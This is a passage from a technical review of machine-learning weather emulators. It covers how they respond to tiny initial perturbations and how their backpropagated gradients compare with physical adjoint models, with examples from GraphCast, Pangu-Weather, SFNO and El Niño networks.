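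| Expected response to tiny differences | ICON | Slow-growth runs | Noisy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth in the first 12 hours | Yes | No | Some; GraphCast comes closest |
| Most growth where rain falls | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern unlike an ordinary ensemble's | Yes (correlation about 0.2) | No (above 0.5) | Varies |
| Spread moves to the smallest scales first | Yes | No | To some extent |
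| Growth mainly from diverging winds, such as outflow from storms | Yes (over 50%) | No (30–40%) | No (under 50%) |
| Forecast range levels off as the differences shrink | Yes, at 12–13 days | No | GraphCast at 15–17 days, NeuralGCM at 17; unclear for the others |

The last row comes from separate 45-day runs with ten sizes of initial difference. It leaves out the 2.5-kilometre ICON, which would have needed too much computing time. The forecast range in that row is the time DKE takes to reach a quarter of its final level. A different threshold would give a different number of days, so the levelling off matters more than the exact limit.

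All the experiments used the same starting date. The averages are global, so they cover many kinds of weather, but more dates would show how much the sizes of the effects vary. The qualitative contrast with ICON probably holds for other dates, since it appears in so many measures.

### Fast growth from numerical noise

GraphCast would have looked fairly good in a study that measured only the early growth rate. Its predictability limit would have seemed to confirm this, since its 15 days on a GPU is not far from ICON's 12 to 13.

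The maps reveal the problem. In ICON, the differences grew in the rainy areas of East Asia, the western Pacific and the Indian Ocean. In GraphCast they were spread evenly, like static. Selz and Craig attribute this to rounding. The emulators use reduced numerical precision on GPUs, and the resulting errors can be larger than a 0.1% perturbation. A GPU can also give slightly different answers when it repeats the same calculation. Moving FourCastNet and NeuralGCM to a CPU eliminated their fast growth, and moving GraphCast reduced its spread by a factor of about five. (Pangu-Weather behaved the same on both, and the researchers could not run Aurora or GenCast on a CPU.)

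Noise can also look like a predictability limit. If rounding adds errors of a fixed size, shrinking the initial differences below that size has no effect, and the forecast range levels off. Some of the noise also falls on large scales, where the emulators amplify it at the usual slow rate. One artefact can therefore produce the growth rate, the shift to small scales and the levelling off, so these are not three independent successes. Rainfall and diverging winds are more useful criteria, since there is no reason for rounding errors to follow either. Another sign of an artefact was that the small-scale noise stopped growing at no more than a tenth of the level where real disagreement between forecasts should level off.

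One control is to run the ensemble with no initial differences and check that the forecasts stay identical. This detects a processor that gives different answers to the same calculation, but not ordinary rounding, which affects identical forecasts in the same way and separates them only once their inputs differ. Testing the effect of rounding therefore requires changing the numerical precision. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran both tests with Pangu-Weather. The spread stayed at zero without a perturbation, and small perturbations grew noticeably faster at lower precision.

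### Networks that predict the past

Selz and Craig attributed the missing growth to the training data. An analysis or reanalysis differs from the true atmosphere by the full normal uncertainty, which is about a thousand times larger than the perturbations they tested. A network that minimises its average error on such data should learn a forecast averaged over the possible true states. That average hardly changes when the input changes by a thousandth of the uncertainty, so training would favour slow error growth.

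Hassanzadeh and colleagues (August 2026) approached the question from an unusual direction. They took pairs of ERA5 states 24 hours apart and trained one network to predict the later state from the earlier one. Then they trained a second network of the same design to predict the earlier state from the later one:

$$x(t-\Delta t) = N_\phi(x(t)).$$

The forecasts were skilful up to 9.1 days ahead, and the "backcasts" up to 6.5 days into the past.

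This is surprising because the atmosphere constantly smooths out small differences, and reversing that process should be hopeless. The simplest case is heat spreading along a metal bar. A temperature ripple with wavenumber $k$ (a larger $k$ means a finer ripple) fades as $e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$, where $\kappa$ measures how readily the bar conducts heat. Running the equation backwards makes the ripple grow as $e^{+\kappa k^2 t}$. A rounding error of $10^{-16}$ then reaches size 1 after a time of about $37/(\kappa k^2)$, which is almost no time for a very fine ripple. Physical models fail in this way when they are run backwards.

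The network has learned by regression which earlier state best fits the present one, and does not run any equation backwards. Its training data contain only realistic states, without the finest motions. The past was still harder to predict than the future, especially in the tropics, where processes that are hard to reverse, such as the release of heat when rain forms, are stronger. For jet-level winds, forecasts stayed skilful 1.91 times as long as backcasts in the tropics, compared with 1.36 and 1.42 times in the northern and southern middle latitudes.

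A backcasting network also predicts well, although its dependencies do not run from cause to effect. If we change today's pressure in the network, its estimate of yesterday's weather changes, even though a change made to the atmosphere today has no effect on yesterday.

### Leaving out the fast variables

Neither the forecasting nor the backcasting networks showed the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute these results to coarse-graining, in which the training data omit small or fast motions, or whole variables. They tested this idea on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that imitates an atmosphere using 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Experimenters can record every variable in this system, which they can't do for the real atmosphere.

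They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error objective. Half predicted forwards and half backwards. Some received only the slow variables and others received all 264. Each network's time step was 1, 5 or 10 steps of the program that solves the equations. A tiny error in the slow variables grows as $e^{\lambda t}$, and the table gives the growth rate $\lambda$ for each network. The last column converts $\lambda$ to a doubling time in days, using the convention that one time unit of the system represents about five days.

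| System | Growth rate per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 ± 6.3 | 4 hours |
| Network with all variables, 1 solver step | 26.8 ± 6.5 | 3 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 1 solver step | 3.05 ± 1.84 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 10 solver steps | 2.81 ± 1.59 | 30 hours |

A network given complete data came close to the true rate of error growth. The spread of its forecasts grew faster for smaller perturbations, as in the butterfly effect, and its backcasts diverged, as they should. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of the network with the least complete data. Without the fast variables, errors grew at about one-eighth of the true rate, and shortening the time step barely changed this.

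This is strong evidence because only the data changed and the right answer was known. The researchers argue that it counts against the averaging explanation, since a network with a squared-error objective can produce fast growth. But the two explanations may be closer than that suggests. Complete data allow only one next state, so there is nothing to average over, but if only the slow variables are given, the fast ones could have many values, and the best squared-error forecast is the average of the next states they would produce. That average can change very little when the input changes slightly.

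They disagree about whether errors in the analysis are necessary. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained emulators on PlaSim, a simplified climate model whose output contains no observational error. These emulators missed the butterfly effect too, although PlaSim itself has it, so analysis errors can't be the whole explanation.

A coarse grid can't be the whole explanation either, because ICON shows the effect with 80-kilometre grid spacing and PlaSim with about 300. But both models take much shorter time steps than most emulators, 20 minutes or less, and calculate rain and clouds as they run. Training an emulator on PlaSim's complete internal state at every step would show whether these differences explain why emulators don't show the effect.

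### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Pangu-Weather has four networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Forecasters use the 24-hour network as much as possible and the others only for the remaining hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, from 24 starting dates in 2020 and 2021.

Small and large perturbations grew at the same slow rate with 24-hour steps, but with 1-hour steps the small ones grew much faster, approaching ICON's rate. The differences between forecasts began at small scales and gradually spread to larger ones. With the shorter steps, the skilful lead time (the point where the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies falls to 0.6) also dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0.

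The researchers call the growth "butterfly-like" and don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect. The fastest early growth did not necessarily occur where it rained, so the 1-hour network has much the same weakness as Selz and Craig's noisy runs, though in its case low precision is not the cause. At late times, its forecasts differed from each other at the smallest scales by more than is physically possible. The forecasts could become unstable poleward of 60 degrees, so the main results exclude those latitudes.

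The trade-off may also have a simpler cause. The 1-hour network takes 24 steps a day instead of one, so its own errors have many more chances to accumulate. A network that slightly amplifies every error at each step would lose skill sooner and spread its ensemble faster. The Pangu-Weather result fits the coarse-graining explanation, but most of the support for that explanation comes from Lorenz 96.

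### Whether a physical model is the right reference

Selz and Craig conclude that conventional models are more reliable than emulators on this question. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, warning that disagreement with a numerical model doesn't by itself make an emulator wrong, because the emulator may have learned to forecast the weather in a different way. Most of what meteorologists know about the butterfly effect comes from numerical models, which have their own errors.

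In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted GraphCast's initial state for each of 732 starting times in 2020 until its forecast followed the weather that actually occurred. This reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%. In 61 longer runs, some skill remained after 33 days. They argue that no initial state should produce such a forecast if tiny errors destroyed all predictability in two weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, so the missing error growth is "not necessarily a deficiency".

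However, the procedure used the later weather to find these initial states. By adjusting millions of numbers per forecast, it could correct the initial state, but it could also compensate for errors in GraphCast. When Pangu-Weather was run from the same initial states, its error fell by only 21% at day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

A year later, the same researchers tested this possibility directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). They kept the original initial state and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. A correction with 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% as many as GraphCast has, again reduced the error at day 10 by 86%. In another experiment, they accepted a change to the initial state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this restriction, the new initial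 states alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%.

Changing either the initial state or the model can therefore make a forecast closely match ten days of past weather. Vonich and Hakim did not extend the model corrections to a month, but they say the new results make their earlier interpretation less certain. The month-long forecasts now look like fairly weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

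The agreement among ICON's versions doesn't prove ICON right, because they share much of their physics and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change. The case for ICON is that it calculates the processes that should produce error growth, and that its errors grow where those processes are active. Slow growth alone is therefore not conclusive evidence of a fault in an emulator, but some other faults can be diagnosed without a physical model. For example, fast growth that disappears when the emulator runs on another processor is an artefact, whatever the true predictability limit is.

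### Perturbations of realistic size

Selz and Craig found that after about two days the spread grew at a similar rate in all the emulators and in ICON. They see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, whose initial errors are much larger, though it might matter in rare situations such as severe thunderstorms over North America.

Some newer emulators create an ensemble by adding their own noise, which produces differences of roughly realistic size. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of these emulators with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, all starting from the same date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between ensemble members moved towards larger scales over time. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the physics-based ensemble and three of the emulators were already at their maximum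 spread at the start. The fourth, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, started well below that level and did not catch up. The conclusion that these emulators lack fast early growth therefore rests mainly on NeuralGCM, and the experiment can't show how the other three would respond to a tiny difference.

A more practical test is whether an emulator reproduces the relationships between errors. In data assimilation, forecast centres combine a short forecast with new observations every few hours. Suppose a balloon over the Pacific measures air 1 K warmer than forecast. The centre needs to know how much to correct the nearby temperature and wind. It can estimate this from the covariances in an ensemble, which measure how strongly the wind at one place varies with the temperature at another.

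Earlier attempts to use emulators for this gave mixed results, and in one study the forecasts drifted away from reality. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) isolated the emulator's contribution in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*. They ran two assimilation systems for a month with real observations from 2018, including satellite measurements. Both systems used MPAS, a physics-based model, for the main forecast. MPAS also ran the 20-member ensemble in one system, while GraphCast ran it in the other. Every six hours, both systems centred the ensemble on the latest MPAS-based analysis, so GraphCast affected the result only through the differences between ensemble members.

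The two ensembles used the same settings to keep their spread from collapsing, and their spread was similar throughout most of the atmosphere. The main forecasts were at least as accurate with GraphCast's ensemble, except near the top of the model, where the researchers had to extrapolate above GraphCast's highest level. The extrapolation may have caused the errors there.

Toedtli and colleagues also examined the response to a single temperature observation about 3 kilometres above the North Pacific. In both MPAS and GraphCast, warmer air came with a clockwise circulation at and above that level, as the balance between temperature and wind requires. MPAS also had a weak counterclockwise circulation below it, but GraphCast did not. With only 20 ensemble members, some of that difference could be due to chance.

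MPAS ran on a coarse 120-kilometre grid to match GraphCast, so the comparison doesn't show that GraphCast would equal the best physical ensembles. Each forecast also lasted only six hours before new observations corrected it. Still, GraphCast handled differences of ordinary size about as well as a physical model of similar resolution. Its response to differences a thousand times smaller was mostly numerical noise.

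## Gradients of weather models compared with physical adjoint models

Each experiment so far changed the initial state in one chosen way and ran the model again, which shows only the effect of that change. A gradient covers all small changes at once. For each number in the initial state, it gives the rate at which a chosen forecast quantity would change if that number alone changed. Meteorologists have long computed such gradients for physical models, so researchers can compare an emulator's gradients with them. The few groups that have done so disagree about how good the emulators' gradients are.

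### Sensitivity by the chain rule

Let $J$ be a single number calculated from the forecast, for example the average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay in 36 hours' time. Its sensitivity is the gradient $\partial J/\partial x_0$, where $x_0$ is the initial state. The forecast takes $n$ steps, $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$. A small change $\delta x_k$ before a step becomes approximately

$$\delta x_{k+1} \approx N'_k\,\delta x_k$$

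after it. Here $N'_k$, the Jacobian, is a table of derivatives whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Meteorologists call a program that carries changes forwards like this a tangent linear model. Chaining the steps together and collecting everything that multiplies $\delta x_0$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = (N'_0)^{T}(N'_1)^{T}\cdots(N'_{n-1})^{T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n},$$

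where $T$ swaps rows and columns. The calculation runs from right to left. It starts with the sensitivity to the final state, which follows from the definition of $J$, and each multiplication moves it one step back in time.

Suppose place A is upwind of place B. In each step, A keeps its temperature, and B's new temperature is the average of A's and its own. Let $J$ be B's temperature after two steps. The sensitivity of $J$ to the final temperatures of A and B is (0, 1). Its sensitivity to their temperatures one step earlier is (0.5, 0.5), and to their starting temperatures it is (0.75, 0.25). Going back in time, the sensitivity moves upwind because the air that ends up at B came from there. Meteorologists expect sensitivities in a real forecast to move upwind in the same way.

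*What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) explains that a perturbed run gives the effect of one change on every forecast quantity, while a backward run gives the effect of every small change on one quantity and takes about as much computation as another forecast. Errico's example is a 24-hour forecast of a rapidly deepening cyclone in February 1982, where $J$ is the average rotation of the lower atmosphere in a box around the cyclone. Adding moisture where the sensitivity was positive and removing it where it was negative had seven times the effect of adding the same amount everywhere, because the effects of the uniform change largely cancelled out. An experiment that tried only the uniform change would have greatly understated how much moisture mattered.

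### The same calculation on two functions

For a physical model, the adjoint model does this backward calculation. Its developers write the transposed derivative of each operation in the forecast program, line by line, or use software that does it for them. A neural network needs no separate adjoint program because backpropagation, the algorithm that trains it, already applies the chain rule backwards through every operation. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the network's parameters, but to get a sensitivity, researchers hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of $J$ with respect to the input. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), which examines a network trained directly on weather observations, accordingly treats backpropagation as equivalent to an adjoint model.

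The formula is the same in both cases, but $N$ is not. One calculation differentiates a physical model and the other differentiates the emulator. Training pushes the emulator's outputs towards the right values, and this constrains its derivatives only indirectly. Suppose the truth is $f(x) = x$ and a network has learned

$$\hat f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x).$$

The network is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which swings between 0 and 2 when it should always be 1. (The two-variable example had the wrong slope with no error on its data.) So an emulator can forecast well and still have poor gradients, even when the code computes those gradients correctly.

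### Exact gradients are still local

Some researchers have made stronger claims for backpropagation. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, write that it "does not assume linear perturbation growth", and they expect it to allow sensitivity studies more than five days ahead, where adjoint models stop being useful. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) makes the milder claim that the method resembles adjoint techniques but requires no explicit linearisation.

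Backpropagation differentiates everything a weather emulator computes, so the gradient is exact for the emulator, apart from rounding, and nobody has to derive a linearised program by hand. Many physical adjoint models simplify or omit clouds and rain.

A gradient gives a linear approximation, however it is computed. If $J = x^2$ and $x = 1$, the exact gradient is 2. Raising $x$ to 1.01 changes $J$ by 0.0201, and the linear estimate is 0.02. Raising $x$ to 2 changes $J$ by 3, and the linear estimate is 2. The gradient is exact in both cases, so the second estimate is worse only because the change in $x$ is larger.

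Adjoint models have this limitation. For the 1982 cyclone, Errico changed the low-level humidity by up to 1 gram per kilogram and ran the full model. The gradient had overestimated the change in $J$ by about a sixth, which is rather good for such a large perturbation. From experience with errors of realistic size, Errico considers adjoint models useful for up to three days for large weather systems in dry conditions, and often for much less time where rain matters.

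An emulator's gradients might stay useful for longer than a physical adjoint model's. In many emulators, small errors grow more slowly than in the atmosphere, so the response to a perturbation may remain nearly linear for more days. If so, the longer range comes from the emulator's behavior rather than from backpropagation, and it could even reflect a fault in the emulator.

Large changes can be handled by repeating the gradient calculation. Vonich and Hakim compute a gradient through GraphCast, adjust the initial state slightly, and then compute a new gradient from the adjusted state. In the experiments where they adjusted the state and the network together, they did this 30 times for a two-day forecast and another 30 times each for four, six, eight and ten days. Each of the 150 gradients is accurate only near the point where it was computed, but the successive adjustments can follow a curved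 path. Errico described the same method for adjoint models in 1997.

### Cyclone Xynthia

In February 2010 the cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe. Baño-Medina and colleagues used it to test SFNO, an emulator trained on ERA5 that forecasts 73 variables in six-hour steps. They defined $J$ as the average near-surface wind energy over the Bay of Biscay at 00:00 on 28 February and backpropagated it through six steps to 12:00 on 26 February. They compared the resulting gradients with maps from a 2014 study of the same storm, which used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based regional model.

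The two sets of maps look very similar. In both, the storm's winds depend most on a filament of moist air inside an atmospheric river, a long band of moisture reaching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. The temperature sensitivities follow the same band. Both models also show an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal in the sensitivity to north–south wind. SFNO's patterns are coarser and have lower peaks. When the researchers lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitivities to pressure-surface height moved west, as expected where weather comes from the west.

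They then added to the initial state a perturbation shaped like the gradient, with maximum values of about 1 K and 1 metre per second. This strengthened the storm's winds, and subtracting the same perturbation weakened them by almost as much. The researchers interpret this symmetry as nearly linear growth. That is consistent with their gradients being useful at 36 hours, but it does little to support the idea that the method doesn't need linearity. As a control, they moved the perturbation 20 degrees west, into an area of low sensitivity, and the forecast barely changed.

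Two results fit less well. SFNO has a positive sensitivity to humidity high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason why conditions there should affect the surface winds a day and a half later. They suggest that the network learned a spurious correlation. SFNO also depends more strongly on geopotential, which measures the height of the pressure surfaces, than on any other kind of variable. This may be why the perturbation changed the surface pressure less than a similar one did in COAMPS.

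The geopotential result may reflect the training data more than the physics in the network. Because heights and winds are in balance, ERA5 contains few states where one changes without the other. Training therefore does not determine how much of the storm's dependence the network assigns to each, and comparing the gradients one variable at a time could make a reasonable network look wrong. It would be fairer to change heights, winds and temperatures together, in balance, and compare the total effect.

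SFNO's training data included Xynthia, but this matters little because the archive doesn't show how the storm would have developed with slightly more moisture. A more serious limitation is that the comparison is, in the researchers' words, "purely qualitative". The maps use different colour scales for the two models, so readers can easily compare the patterns but may overlook differences in strength.

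### A single point in the jet stream

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about GraphCast in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. Many forecast centres use an adjoint model to adjust the initial state until a short forecast fits the latest observations, and the researchers asked whether an emulator's gradients could do the same. They used MPAS-A, the atmospheric version of MPAS, as their reference.

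They first checked that they had differentiated GraphCast correctly. If $M$ is the tangent linear model and $M^T$ its adjoint, then for any two vectors $u$ and $v$ the inner product of $Mu$ with $v$ must equal that of $u$ with $M^T v$. The two values agreed to 15 digits. They also confirmed that the tangent linear model matched the full network for small enough perturbations. The results that follow are therefore properties of GraphCast and not the result of a programming error.

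In an experiment starting at midnight on 1 January 2022, Tian and colleagues changed the east–west wind at one point in the core of a jet stream and followed the linear response for six hours. GraphCast and MPAS-A both developed a wave downstream, but the waves differed in strength and reach and had opposite signs at the level of the jet. In GraphCast, but not in MPAS-A, a strong response also remained exactly where the perturbation had started and extended above and below that point. Air in a jet of 50 metres per second travels about 1,080 kilometres in six hours, so it is unclear what could keep the disturbance in place.

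Next they took the temperature at that point as $J$ and ran the calculation backwards. MPAS-A's temperature sensitivity lay upstream, as the toy example would suggest. GraphCast had no temperature sensitivity except at the point itself. Its sensitivities to wind resembled MPAS-A's but were noisy, especially in the vertical, and its sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as strong, mostly above the jet. NeuralGCM, which has a conventional solver, had sensible upstream patterns, but also noise at various heights that probably comes from its neural-network part. The same team published a journal article in 2026 that reports the same faults, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

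The humidity result is the weakest of these. MPAS-A's adjoint covers only the large-scale flow and omits condensation, which is the main way moisture affects the wind and temperature. A complete adjoint would probably have had stronger humidity sensitivities too. There is also very little water vapour above the jet, so a large sensitivity per gram there might correspond to a small effect for any realistic change.

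The signal that stays in place is harder to justify, but it may arise because GraphCast predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the latest snapshot. A disturbance in the input therefore passes directly into the output unless the network has learned to cancel it. ERA5 has no disturbances confined to one variable at one grid point, so training did little to teach the network to cancel them.

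Tian and colleagues warn that the same faults would spoil ensemble methods. Toedtli and colleagues ran a month of assimilation with a GraphCast ensemble, and it went better than this warning suggests. Ensemble members differ over large areas and in many variables, so their differences are much more like those in GraphCast's training data.

Penny (2026), in *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, a talk at a machine-learning workshop, blames the training objective, applying Selz and Craig's argument about averaging to the Jacobian. Penny also expects such gradients to leave any optimisation stuck in meaningless solutions, and thinks hybrids like NeuralGCM should do better. The warning about optimisation looks too strong. Vonich and Hakim greatly improved GraphCast's forecasts using its own gradients, so these can't be mostly noise as descriptions of GraphCast's behaviour. But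 in later experiments they did add a penalty against fine-scale noise in the initial state. GraphCast damps such noise in its first step, so the noise barely affects the forecast error and minimising that error doesn't remove it.

### Scoring a gradient

Both of these studies compare maps by eye. Two numbers can replace or at least supplement that judgement. Let $g$ be the reference gradient and $\hat g$ the network's. The relative error is

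$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat g - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity is

$$C = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

In the two-variable example, the network's gradient was (0.5, 0.5) and the true gradient was (1, 0). Their difference is (−0.5, 0.5), which has length $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. The true gradient has length 1, so $E \approx 0.71$. The dot product is 0.5 and the network's gradient also has length 0.71, so $C = 0.5/0.71 \approx 0.71$. The two scores are equal here by coincidence. If the network's gradient were (1, 1), $C$ would still be 0.71 because the direction is unchanged, but $E$ would rise to 1.

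In general, if the network's gradient is $r$ times as long as the reference,

$$E^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rC.$$

A gradient of all zeros has a relative error of $E = 1$, so any network with $E > 1$ does worse than all zeros by this measure.

### Four networks trained on the same convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026; not the Chen group that compared ensembles of emulators) used these scores in a setting where the reference fits the data exactly. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, they simulated a thin layer of fluid, warm at the bottom and cold at the top, in which plumes rise and sink. The simulator has its own adjoint, so the same equations produced both the training data and the reference gradients, on the same grid and for the same variables.

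They trained four networks of different designs on 50 simulations, with the same loss and training schedule, and tested them on 20 more. All four forecast well, with errors still below about 12% of the size of the fields after 100 steps. For the sensitivity test, $J$ was the average temperature in a small region after 20 steps. The table ranks the networks by forecast accuracy and gives the average scores of their gradients.

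| Network | Forecast accuracy | Relative error of gradient | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1st | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2nd | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3rd | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4th | about 2 | 0.3 |

The Swin Transformer was the second most accurate forecaster, and over these 20 steps it was nearly as accurate as the best, but its gradients were no better than those of the worst forecaster. In the adjoint's map, the early temperature sensitivity is a continuous band beside a plume that later enters the target region. The Swin Transformer's map has scattered patches of both signs, too strong near the target and almost absent along much of the band. Three of the four networks have an average relative error above 1, so a blank map would have a smaller error. Putting a cosine of 0.3 and a relative error of 2 into the formula gives $r \approx 2$, which suggests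 that the two worst gradients are misdirected and about twice as long as they should be. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over many fields. A cosine of 0.3 still means some resemblance, because unrelated random fields on this grid would average close to 0.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether nonlinearity could account for the mismatch. They perturbed the initial state by various amounts and ran both the simulator and the networks. Each network's gradient predicted that network's response well, and the adjoint predicted the simulator's response well except for the largest perturbations. But the networks' responses differed from the simulator's by much more than nonlinearity could explain. The gradients were therefore accurate, and the mismatch arose because the networks had learned the wrong dependencies. The networks differed from one another in the same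 way for other target regions and longer forecasts.

The reason IFactFormer-RB did so well is less clear. Chen and colleagues think its design may preserve the direction in which effects travel, but they call this a hypothesis because the networks could also differ in size and by chance in training. Training each design several times from different random starts would show how much the scores vary by chance. If they varied a lot, the ranking would be weak evidence about the designs.

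The result also suggests that complete data may be necessary for good sensitivities but isn't sufficient. In the Lorenz 96 experiments of Hassanzadeh and colleagues, a network that received every variable came close to the true rate of error growth. But three of these four networks had poor gradients, even though all four received the complete state of the fluid with no observational error.

### Good forecasts and poor gradients in Lorenz-63

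A much smaller system allows a comparison at thousands of states. Lorenz-63 consists of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection:

$$\dot x = 10(y-x),\qquad \dot y = x(28-z)-y,\qquad \dot z = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Small errors grow little within a lobe but a great deal near the crossing. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its typical error was under 1%. They computed the true sensitivities from the equations.

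Higgs and colleagues mainly wanted to evaluate seven methods that researchers use to explain a network's output. One is the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity. Others estimate each input's contribution, for instance by multiplying the input by its gradient. If $f = 2x$ and $x = 0$, the sensitivity is 2 but the contribution is 0. Higgs and colleagues therefore built a separate reference for each family of methods, replacing the network's derivatives with those of the equations. Six of the seven methods matched their own family's reference closely in size, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. The correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 against the wrong family's reference. A contribution map could therefore differ greatly from an adjoint even if the network were perfect.

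The network's gradients agreed best with the equations near the crossing, although its forecasts tended to be slightly worse there, as expected in a chaotic system. The agreement was worse in the lobes, where forecasts were easiest. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors hardly grow in the lobes, so wrong sensitivities there barely increase the training loss. Near the crossing, wrong sensitivities lead to large errors, so training corrects the sensitivities.

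This explanation is convincing, although part of the pattern may come from the score, which Higgs and colleagues based on the angle between gradients. Gradients tend to be small in the lobes, and the same absolute error can rotate a small vector more than a large one. Some of the poor agreement may therefore involve dependencies too weak to matter much.

### Why the studies disagree

Baño-Medina and colleagues and Tian and colleagues came to nearly opposite conclusions about emulators trained on the same reanalysis. The different networks they tested may fully explain this, but they also computed the sensitivity of different quantities. Baño-Medina and colleagues used wind energy averaged over about 500 grid points in the Bay of Biscay, which cancels much of the noise, while Tian and colleagues used temperature at a single point, with no averaging. After 36 hours, most of the relevant sensitivity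 also lies far from the target, so a signal that stayed at the target would not disturb it.

In both comparisons, the learned and physical models are set up differently. Baño-Medina and colleagues note that COAMPS started from a different analysis, has different variables and levels, and includes vertical motion in the wind energy. Chen and colleagues object that a discrepancy in such a comparison may come from differences between the systems rather than from the learned gradients. This objection weakens the findings of Tian and colleagues, who found discrepancies, more than those of the Xynthia study, which found agreement despite the mismatch. Some of that agreement was to be expected, though, because any model that carries moist air along with the wind will put the sensitivity somewhere upstream in the atmospheric river.

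The apparent agreement also depends on how the gradients are compared. A meteorologist who sees the right band of sensitivity slightly out of place will probably call it a good match. Cosine similarity is much stricter, because a narrow band displaced by its own width no longer overlaps the reference and scores about 0. AFNO's gradients in the convection experiment were partly displaced in this way, so their score of 0.5 may understate how well they match the reference. When comparing maps by eye, people can also easily miss that a gradient is twice as strong as it should be. SFNO's maps were not scored, and their scores might have been well below what their appearance suggests.

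The convection scores are averages over 20 simulations, but the Xynthia study covers only one storm and the jet-stream study only one date. An intense, fast-growing storm resembles the crossing in Lorenz-63 more than the lobes, so an emulator's gradients may be most accurate in such weather, and quiet days would be a harder test.

A matched experiment is feasible at the scale of real weather. Researchers could train an emulator on the output of a physical model that has a complete adjoint, including moist processes, and score the emulator's gradients against the adjoint's over a few dozen storms and quiet days. Clark and colleagues have already trained a climate emulator on a simulator's output, so most of the effort would go into the adjoint.

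## Checks on learned sensitivities when no adjoint exists

Most emulators have no matching adjoint model to supply reference gradients. After their convection experiment, Chen and colleagues applied three indirect checks to the gradients of one such emulator, a network that forecasts El Niño. Other researchers have found a perturbation with one model and run it in another, which adds evidence from outside the network.

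El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years. It is the warm phase of the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), a cycle that also has a cold phase. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025) presents CTEFNet, a network that takes 12 months of nine fields, including sea surface temperature and wind stress (the drag of the wind on the water). It predicts the Niño 3.4 index, the temperature anomaly in a box on the equator, for the next 24 months, and its forecasts are useful up to 20 months ahead. It was trained on simulations from 18 climate models.

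### Stability across events

For each of 11 El Niños between 1980 and 2021, Chen and colleagues computed the gradient of the predicted index around the event's peak. They averaged the 11 maps and kept only the grid points where the average differed from zero at the 5% significance level. The pattern remained when they left out the extreme events of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16 one at a time.

This makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one unusual event, or from noise that varies between events. But the check can't detect an error that the network makes every time, because all 11 maps come from the same trained network. If CTEFNet were perfectly linear, its gradient would be identical in every event, and every nonzero value would be significant in the test, whether or not it was correct. Retraining the network from several random starts would be a useful further check, because dependencies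 that the data don't determine would probably differ between the retrained networks.

Averaging can also hide real differences between events. In *Tracing Uncertainties of Extreme El Niño Prediction to Mesoscale Ocean Currents*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an ocean network on a reanalysis and searched for the errors in the initial currents, limited to 5% of the usual size of current anomalies, that would most damage a forecast about a year later. The most damaging errors were in the eastern Pacific for the 1997–98 El Niño and in the western Pacific for 2015–16. Both greatly weakened the predicted El Niño. An average of the two maps would show two moderately sensitive regions and describe neither event well. CTEFNet is a different network, and a worst-case error is not the same as a gradient, so CTEFNet's average may hide less. Comparing its 11 individual maps would show how much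 they differ from the average.

### Agreement with the network's own responses

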